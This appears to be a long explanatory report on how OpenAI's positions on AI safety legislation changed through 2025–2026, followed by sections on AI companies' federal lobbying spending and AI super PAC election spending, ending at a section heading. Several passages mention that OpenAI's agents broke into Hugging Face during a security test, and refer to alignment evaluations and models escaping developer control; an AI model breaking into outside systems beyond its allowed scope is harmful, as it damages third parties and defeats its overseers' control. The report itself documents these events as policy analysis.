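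OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not prove that it was against audits, because the bill would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm and required them to keep the ability to shut a model down completely. But if OpenAI objected mainly to liability, it could have said so and offered to support the rest. Anthropic also had serious objections, and it sent the legislators specific amendments.

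In its January 2025 policy paper *AI in America*, published shortly before President Trump returned to office, OpenAI asked the federal government to set up a "defined, voluntary pathway" for testing models. In exchange for using it, companies would be exempt from state rules on the same risks. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the offer in a March submission to the White House. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and those that did would receive protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a law was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. He complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

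OpenAI twice suggested a scheme that no company would have to join, the second time in March 2025, when the new administration was inviting suggestions. These two proposals are harder to reconcile with the blueprint than OpenAI's letter against California's SB 1047. If OpenAI had objected only to a state writing the rules instead of the federal government, it could have asked for federal audits. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed almost exactly that to the Senate two years before.

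### SB 53, the RAISE Act and a subpoena

OpenAI took a similar offer to California while legislators were working on SB 53. OpenAI (2025) announced on 12 August that it had written to Newsom about "harmonizing" state rules with national and emerging global standards. It asked readers to imagine how hard the space race would have been if each state had regulated transistors. The key request was for a safe harbour. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a hostile Substack essay by nomadsvagabonds, says this would have exempted developers from California's rules if they complied with federal and international frameworks. The federal framework then consisted of voluntary testing agreements, so a developer could have satisfied California by joining a scheme it was free to leave.

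Newsom signed an amended SB 53 that September. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill, giving up provisions on safety and liability, after lobbying by the technology industry. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed that requirement because of industry opposition, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Both reports attribute the changes to the industry in general, and other companies also lobbied, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI for every deletion.

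OpenAI became more supportive of both laws after they passed. In February, Lehane (2026) called them "landmark" legislation in a Fox News article, *AI raises the stakes for national security*. Later in the year he wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is true of the enacted law, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a law that OpenAI had opposed, which is closer to how the company behaved while the bill could still be changed.

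During that period OpenAI also clashed with Encode, a small non-profit that had co-sponsored SB 53 and filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. In October, Calvin wrote publicly that the company had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while SB 53 was before the legislature.

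Kwon replied that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Calvin denied that Musk had funded any of Encode's work. Kwon's answer adequately explains the questions about money, since a company may reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is financing a group that files briefs against it. It is much less adequate for the messages to legislators, which have no obvious connection with OpenAI's corporate structure. Even some people at OpenAI were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, who later discussed the blueprint with Altman at its launch, wrote at the time that the episode "doesn't seem great".

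Encode, a small group, had to find lawyers and time to answer OpenAI's subpoena in the last weeks of the campaign for SB 53. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company meant to frighten anyone.

### Illinois, from a shield to an audit

On 10 April 2026, four days after the blueprint came out, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) cited a Wired report that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, had introduced it in February, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" from a frontier model, such as mass deaths, even if the developer had been careless, provided it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

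The blueprint left open who should compensate the victims of an AI disaster. In Illinois, OpenAI was supporting a bill that favoured developers on this question. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when their models severely harmed a child.

OpenAI changed sides within about five weeks. Capitol Fax reported that by 15 May the company had disavowed the liability provision and joined Anthropic in endorsing the rival bill, SB 315 (formerly SB 3261). AI safety organisations supported the bill, which by then focused on catastrophic risks.

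Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of audit reports, and requires an anonymous channel for employees' complaints, with monthly updates to the person who complained.

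OpenAI's support for SB 315 is the best evidence that the company is willing to accept rules that bind it. It endorsed the bill before the governor signed it, and gave up another bill that would have suited it better. Calvin, who had good reason to be grudging, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised.

The audits required by the Illinois law are narrower than those in the blueprint, which spoke of auditing the models themselves before and after release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The law also adds less of a new burden than it may appear to, because, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out, its definitions and requirements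 are nearly identical to those in the California and New York laws.

OpenAI wanted other states to copy these laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, an essay of 15 July, Lehane (2026) called the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. He warned against "policy creep", where states add further requirements of their own, and thought they should leave highly technical reviews of models to federal experts.

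### What OpenAI asked Congress for in June and September

OpenAI published a second and far more specific policy paper on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asked Congress to require a government test of the most capable models before release. CAISI would run the tests and recommend changes, but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings with its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

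Less than two months after the news about SB 3444, OpenAI also wrote in the paper that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors". It asked Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. In 2025 it had offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption, so by June 2026 it was offering a good deal more.

Altman was in Washington that week to make the case in person, and met Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. He urged Congress to reject any requirement for approval before release. He also wanted it to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department and hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. In *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Stanciuc (2026) read the visit as an attempt to keep testing voluntary, as it was under the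 executive order that Trump had just signed. That reading does not fit with OpenAI's position, because the company asked for compulsory tests in its paper but wanted to decide for itself whether to release a model after testing.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this reasonable. *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* quotes him as saying that tests by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, were the way to keep testing from turning into licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which later received one of OpenAI's research grants, argued that OpenAI's paper reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence of steps, and that the most important steps depend on prerequisites OpenAI does not state. For example, the compulsory test would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but OpenAI gave no date for that and no way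 of deciding when it had happened, so a company could sincerely support the test and not face one for years.

Altman was vaguer when he returned to Washington on 29 July. He told reporters that he supported federal legislation and was "certainly" in favour of guardrails on AI and cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). He said the government needed to be able to test models with new levels of capability, but did not commit to mandatory vetting. This may not have been a retreat from the June paper, since "vetting" can mean either testing a model or approving it.

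On 21 August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. 凤凰网's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026) reports that the company suggested requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout a model's development. OpenAI gave "recent events" as a reason. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but that the request could also hinder competitors.

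The September request came in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an essay dated 9 September. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. The next day, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked for mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment, which test whether a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Lehane's essay mentions such a requirement, but as one OpenAI had imposed on its own Astra model before wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to impose it on all developers.

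Compulsory testing before release was therefore not new in September. Lehane referred Congress to the June paper for the outline of a federal law, and his changes to that outline are fairly specific.

| Subject | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before release | Compulsory once CAISI is ready | Common testing requirements, on the lines of the June paper |
| Power to block a release | OpenAI rejects it | No mention of it, but governments should set shared standards for when development slows or stops |
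| Incidents | Companies report those involving deployed models | Companies also notify outside organisations that their models break into during development or testing |
| Misbehaving models | Outside assessors review how companies monitor them | Companies have a legal duty to monitor them |
| State laws | Congress preempts those on frontier safety once a full federal framework exists | No mention of preemption; states "should continue to move" until Congress acts |
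| Timing | New duties come in stages | Congress acts before it adjourns |

The most concrete change is in the row on incidents. The reporting rule OpenAI proposed in June would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were being tested and were not on the market. In September, OpenAI asked for a duty that would have applied to its own recent conduct.

Lehane's silence on preemption is harder to interpret. He may have dropped the demand, or he may have felt no need to repeat it because it was already in a paper he was recommending. He also did not withdraw OpenAI's objection to approval before release. A government that could stop the development of a model would have more power than one that could only delay its launch, but Lehane did not say who would enforce the shared standards or whether companies would have to obey them.

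Lehane's essay named four California bills but no federal one. Seven weeks earlier, sponsors had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes an emergency power to suspend a model. Lehane wrote only that OpenAI would "expect to support legislation that materially raises the safety bar". The company may have been more definite in private, since it was reportedly the most supportive of the Senate talks. But a reader of the essay could not tell whether OpenAI would accept the suspension power, the strongest in the one detailed bill before Congress.

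His state endorsements came late, after all four bills had passed the legislature, and Stanciuc reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI (2026) had written to the governor in August, though, about SB 1119, which covers children's use of companion chatbots. Lehane did change his position on SB 813, which creates a process for designating private organisations that can assess AI risks. In July he had wanted states to keep out of technical reviews. In September he still preferred a federal system but accepted that California could start one.

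### Why the position moved

OpenAI usually explains its record by saying that it prefers federal rules, a position it has stated consistently since 2024. This could explain its letter against SB 1047, but not why it asked the federal government for a voluntary scheme in 2025. OpenAI also didn't oppose all state laws in 2024, since it supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content. The preference would be easier to believe if OpenAI backed a strict federal bill that left state laws alone, or opposed a weak one that cancelled them.

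OpenAI's record is better explained by objections to how bills were drafted. The company now supports three state laws that require disclosure, reporting and, in Illinois, audits, and none of them lets the state stop a release. Until this spring it resisted liability whenever the subject came up, including with SB 1047, in its 2025 request to the White House and with SB 3444. On this view, OpenAI has long been willing to let outsiders inspect it but unwilling to let courts or officials impose large costs on it. That position is coherent, but it concedes much less than the one Altman described in 2023. The letter on SB 1047 counts against this explanation if Wiener was right that OpenAI did not object to any particular provision. Senator Van Hollen's plan to make developers liable for the risks their products create would be a good test, because OpenAI would have to show what it now means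 by rejecting blanket safe harbours.

Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four California bills in the past but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". That explanation fits OpenAI's positions in August and September well, since its new requests on monitoring and notifying victims correspond closely to what went wrong in the July attack on Hugging Face. But the attack cannot explain why OpenAI had already praised SB 53 in February, endorsed SB 315 in May and asked for compulsory tests in June. Earlier evidence about capabilities might explain those positions, and OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the dated test results that persuaded it. It could also say which of the four bills it had declined to support, and why.

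OpenAI also has tactical reasons to support state safety laws. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported in May that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering, and that Lehane's campaign in the states was a backup. If states are going to pass safety laws anyway, a company does better to help write a mild one and encourage other states to copy it than to fight each law. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) saw the same approach in the company's negotiations over a law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. That law, too, could become a national standard.

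Tactics best explain the timing of OpenAI's changes in position. The company started to praise state laws after it had failed to stop them, and its requests grew as the political mood turned against the industry. But a company can act from both tactics and conviction, and one that accepts audits for tactical reasons will still have to undergo them. OpenAI's position on SB 315 is harder to explain as purely tactical, because the company could have stayed neutral with little harm to itself.

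It seems likely that OpenAI really does accept inspection, came to accept mandatory rules partly because it was losing the argument against them, and learned something from its own accident in July. The charge that it supports policies in general but opposes specific measures was fair when the blueprint appeared. By September the charge no longer held for audits and incident reports, but it still applied to the economic proposals and to liability, where OpenAI had changed what it said but had not yet backed a bill.

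Pending bills would provide better evidence. For example, OpenAI supports the audits in the Massachusetts bill, so it would be telling if its lobbyists there asked for a later start date or a narrower definition of a frontier developer. Such requests usually reach legislators in private emails and marked-up drafts, so a company can publish an essay in favour of a bill while privately sending its sponsor amendments.

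## How much do OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic spend on lobbying, and what do they lobby on?

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on private contacts with legislators and officials, but not what they ask for. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both set company records, and neither had a federal lobbyist four years earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One is a bipartisan group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

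The table shows how much the companies spent on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from quarterly reviews of the filings, beginning with Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025).

| Quarter | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.84 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
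| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 1.97 | 1.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.9 | Combined figure only | Combined figure only |

OpenAI's non-profit arm spent another $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). Anthropic has outspent OpenAI in most quarters since then, though OpenAI spent slightly more at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

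Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second. The combined figure does not show how much of the increase was Nvidia's. The watchdog also seems to count more spending than the companies do. Its growth rate implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, while the companies' own reports add up to $4.42 million.

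### How the reporting works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines lobbying as contacting members of Congress, their staff or senior executive branch officials to influence laws, regulations, policies or government contracts, along with the research and planning behind those contacts. A company must list an employee as a lobbyist if they make more than one such contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months.

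Companies have 20 days after each quarter to file their lobbying reports. A company with its own lobbyists enters its expenses on the *Lobbying Report* (2026) form, while an outside lobbying firm enters its income from one client. Both figures are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The filer lists the subjects and bills it lobbied on and the bodies its lobbyists contacted, such as the Senate or the Commerce Department, but does not have to name the people they met.

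Outside lobbying firms register separately for each client. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, for example, filed a *Lobbying Registration* to work for Anthropic from 17 December 2025. Anthropic's own total should already include what it pays such firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts the same money twice. This may be why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, while the company reported $1.01 million and $840,000.

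The Act exempts speeches, articles, testimony to committees and replies to public requests for comment. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, which asked for protection from state laws, was apparently a reply to such a request. The cost of preparing the blueprint would count as lobbying spending only if OpenAI's staff wrote it for use in meetings with officials, and OpenAI itself decides whether they did.

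Altman almost certainly spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying, so OpenAI does not have to list him as a lobbyist. When he met Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries in June, OpenAI should have added the relevant part of his salary and travel costs to its lobbying total. That sum is small, but few hired lobbyists could arrange meetings with both parties' House leaders in one week.

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count. They had 307 in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). Meta had 86 in both quarters. Most of them presumably work for outside firms, since Meta's filing for the third quarter of 2025 listed only 12 lobbyists of its own, according to the data vendor Legis1.

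Anthropic listed four lobbyists in its filing for that quarter. Legis1 reports that at least three of them had worked in Congress, one as a chief of staff. OpenAI went from three lobbyists in 2023 to 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money.

### The subjects in the filings

Meta's filings cover the widest range of subjects. In early 2025 the company lobbied on political advertising, encryption, digital taxes and immigration as well as AI. By the second quarter of 2026 its main lobbying topics included online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

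Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* explains that lobbyists do not have to break down their spending by subject. Nobody outside Meta can therefore tell how much of its $5.99 million went on AI. If a tenth did, Meta spent half as much on AI as OpenAI spent on all its lobbying, and if half did, Meta spent nearly as much on AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on all of theirs. Bloomberg Government's estimate that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 has the same problem, because some of those fees also paid for lobbying on other subjects.

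A subject heading also shows little about what a company wants. Meta lists online child safety, and Issue One, a critic of the company, reports that Meta tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act giving the industry complete immunity from legal claims over child safety and privacy. A company asking for stricter protection of children would have used the same heading.

OpenAI lobbied mainly on copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Privacy became another main subject in the second quarter. Infrastructure fits the blueprint's requests on electricity, and copyright matters to any company that trains models on other people's work. Axios does not list the blueprint's proposals on the wealth fund, taxes or the safety net, but it names only the main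 subjects, so OpenAI's lobbyists may have raised them under a broader heading.

Anthropic's lobbying topics have followed its policy disputes more closely. Its spending more than doubled in the second quarter of 2025, when it lobbied on the AI provisions of the budget bill. Those provisions then included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Amodei publicly opposed. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that in the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on export controls and the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones. Anthropic can defend the act on national security grounds, but as a very large buyer of chips it would also benefit commercially.

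In early 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models in classified work, and its lobbying filing listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department's export controls forced its models offline, and that quarter it lobbied mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy described OpenAI and Anthropic as "two companies with different exposure buying down different risks", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026). He thought Anthropic had learned in June how much a single agency's decision could hurt it. His account explains well what the companies lobby on, but the events of June cannot explain most of the growth in Anthropic's spending, which had already more than quadrupled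 in the year to the first quarter. The Pentagon dispute is a more likely cause, so some of Anthropic's extra lobbying was probably meant to keep a customer.

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that AI laboratories also took an interest in antitrust law in the third quarter of 2026. They might want an exemption from the law's ban on collusion between competitors so that they could delay dangerous models together, or they might want the government to enforce the law more strictly against Google or Microsoft.

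### The sums in proportion

Meta spends far more on lobbying in Washington than Anthropic or OpenAI, although the gap has narrowed. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent three times as much as Anthropic and five times as much as OpenAI. Since the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic's quarterly spending had risen more than fivefold, an increase of only $1.6 million, and OpenAI's had roughly doubled, while Meta's had fallen by a quarter.

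Meta's fall is also misleading, because it spent most in the first quarter of both years. Its 2026 spending was 11 per cent lower than a year earlier in the first quarter, 3 per cent higher in the second and 1 per cent higher in the third. Its lobbying has hardly grown during the AI boom, perhaps because it was already so large. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

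Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than the $4.18 million spent by Lockheed Martin, the biggest spender among defence contractors. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia and almost as much as the software company Oracle, both far older companies.

All of these sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Meta takes in enough to cover a quarter's lobbying in about 12 minutes. OpenAI would need about 13 minutes to cover its second-quarter lobbying at the revenue it had reached by late November, though it would have needed somewhat longer in the spring if its revenue was lower then. The two companies therefore spend a similar share of their revenue on lobbying. Anthropic raised enough in its November share sale to lobby at its second-quarter rate for 10,000 years.

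These companies could easily afford to spend ten times as much on lobbying, so something other than money must be limiting their spending. They may run out of useful people to hire or legislators with time to meet them. Their executives may also believe other methods work better.

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic spent $18.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 alone, more than the $15 million annual budget that CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, had when the House began drafting its AI bill. But about 70 per cent of the lobbying money was Meta's, and Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

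### Influence that the totals leave out

The federal figures in the table exclude lobbying in the states, where much of the law on frontier AI has been made so far. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting rival bills in Illinois. The outcome was a state law that requires yearly audits of both companies.

Firms can also be paid for political advice without registering as lobbyists for the client. Bloomberg Government reports that Forbes Tate Partners, one of the top 20 lobbying firms by AI revenue in 2025, helps the AI defence company TurbineOne with messaging but is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could buy similar help without disclosing it. Trade associations also lobby under their own names, including the Data Center Coalition, which spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a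 year earlier.

Lobbying totals also leave out research funding. In August, OpenAI gave $1 million in cash to 14 policy projects, nearly as much as it spent on lobbying in the second quarter. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research on AI's economic effects, more than 50 times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. It would be unfair to count all of this money as influence, because independent researchers may reach conclusions their funders dislike. But legislators read such research, and a company that chooses which projects to fund has some say in which questions get answered.

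The lobbying totals also exclude most advertising aimed at the public and most election money. The AI industry had committed at least $265 million to elections through super PACs by July, according to Quartz (2026).

Some access to government costs almost nothing. In 2026 Zuckerberg joined a White House advisory council on AI, hours after juries in two states had found Meta negligent over harm to children, according to Issue One. The Lobbying Disclosure Act probably doesn't cover what he says there, because it exempts what people say as members of federal advisory committees. Issue One also says the White House intervened to spare him from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July, and it treats this access as something Meta bought. The sequence of events is consistent with that, but a president who wanted American companies to win the AI race might have appointed Zuckerberg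 anyway.

### Which way the money pushes

Anthropic spent 64 per cent more than OpenAI on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. In June, it was asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, while Altman was urging Congress not to require approval before release. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was talking about campaign donations as well as lobbying, but his claim is too sweeping for lobbying.

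The AI companies also have well-funded opponents. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI spent $620,000 lobbying on subjects including copyright, while the Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million lobbying on copyright, AI and trade.

But Anthropic's larger budget does not mean it always lobbies for the strictest rules. In October 2026 it circulated a draft federal AI bill among a small number of congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms, which became public only because Politico obtained the confidential text. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to be on about the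 scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

This was stricter than existing federal law, which requires no such evaluation, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden SB 53, the California safety law it had endorsed a year earlier. That was consistent with the company's position, since it had always said it would prefer a federal standard, but safety advocates had expected a company with its reputation to propose a tougher standard.

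Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had welcomed the blueprint's audits in April, said the draft could make it harder to stop dangerous models. The Commerce Department's export controls had taken Anthropic's own models offline in June, which makes his warning more plausible. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise its language on preemption and reconsider the risk thresholds.

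Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter is due on 20 January 2027. It should give the total spent and name the subject, but Anthropic does not have to attach the draft or explain what it changed.

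## What did AI super PACs spend in the 2026 elections, and what did it achieve?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, about four times what OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. It is hard to name a seat that changed hands because of the money. The largest sum they spent on a close race in November supported a candidate who lost, and a candidate whom neither side of the industry had backed won the most expensive primary.

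*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the $79 million figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It is much less than the $265 million the industry had reportedly committed to elections by July. Donors had pledged some of that money but not paid it, some went to state races, and some was still in the bank after the elections.

### Who paid for the networks

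Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to its backers. Its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation", as quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. Two affiliated super PACs do most of its campaigning, Think Big among Democrats and American Mission among Republicans.

Most of Leading the Future's money came from two sources. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave $50 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In a later article, Stan reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, which is apparently the same $50 million.

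In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). But its own filings showed only about $75 million by the end of June (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). The affiliates may have had other donors, and the announcement may have included pledges, but the larger figure was useful for intimidating opponents in any case.

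Two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded the non-profit Public First Action in November 2025. It has three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which is bipartisan. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

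Dario Amodei's own donation, $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, came with no such limit. Five other Anthropic employees together gave the super PAC more than $2 million.

Much more of the network's election money came from the non-profit. In the second quarter, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action does not publish its donors, so nobody outside the group can check who paid for that transfer. Carson has said that the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website.

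Anthropic's restriction probably kept its own dollars out of campaigns. Before Anthropic's second donation, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). About $60 million of that came from other donors, which was more than its super PACs had spent in total. Still, having $40 million for advertising and policy work lets the non-profit put more of its other money into elections, so the restriction doesn't necessarily limit how much Anthropic's donation helps the candidates the network supports.

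Meta funded political groups directly and focused on the states. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, runs with consulting firms from both parties, according to Quartz. It gave another $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). Both groups aimed to counter state AI bills that Meta had complained about, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Filings collected by ProPublica show that the American Technology Excellence Project gave $6 million to other organisations. Later reports put the number of Meta-funded super PACs at four.

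Meta then took back more than a third of the money. The Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in July and August, and the California group refunded $3 million, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The groups supported candidates from both parties, especially in states considering AI laws or a pause on new data centres. In California they spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

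| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | More than $140 million, with affiliates | More than $80 million, before Anthropic's second donation | $65 million |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from use in elections; Amodei, $1 million | Meta, $65 million |
| Main known transfers | $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission | Nearly $10 million from the non-profit, and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, to Jobs and Democracy | $25 million back to Meta |
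| Spent on November's congressional elections | About $10 million | $1.1 million by 26 October | None reported; they concentrated on state elections |

OpenAI does not appear among Leading the Future's reported donors. The Washington Examiner lists a $5,000 donation from "OpenAI" to the Public First super PAC, but Axios describes the same quarter's donors as OpenAI employees. Federal forms ask donors to name their employer, so the newspaper probably mistook an employee's gift for the company's.

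The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants stricter limits on political money, names OpenAI in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) among the companies and people who gave a combined $180 million to super PACs and non-profits. The total also includes money from Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and others, so it does not show how much OpenAI itself gave. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's president and some of its investors paid for most of Leading the Future, but no published figure shows OpenAI paying for any of it.

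### The Delaware companies

Public First Action conceals its donors. Leading the Future's network has concealed its suppliers by passing more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. American Mission reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, for services ranging from advertising to consulting.

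Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, whom they pay. In May the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that the two companies were hiding which consultants, pollsters and advertisers actually did the work. Shanna Ports, one of its lawyers, suggested that these suppliers might not want the public to know about their involvement. A Democratic consultant, for example, could lose clients for helping to attack a popular Democrat. Super PACs are also barred from coordinating their spending with candidates, and the names would help outsiders check whether a super PAC and a candidate shared a consultant.

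Leading the Future has said that its methods are legal, and nobody has established otherwise. When The Intercept published its investigation in late October, the FEC had too few commissioners for a quorum, so it could not have ruled on the complaint.

### The race for Manhattan

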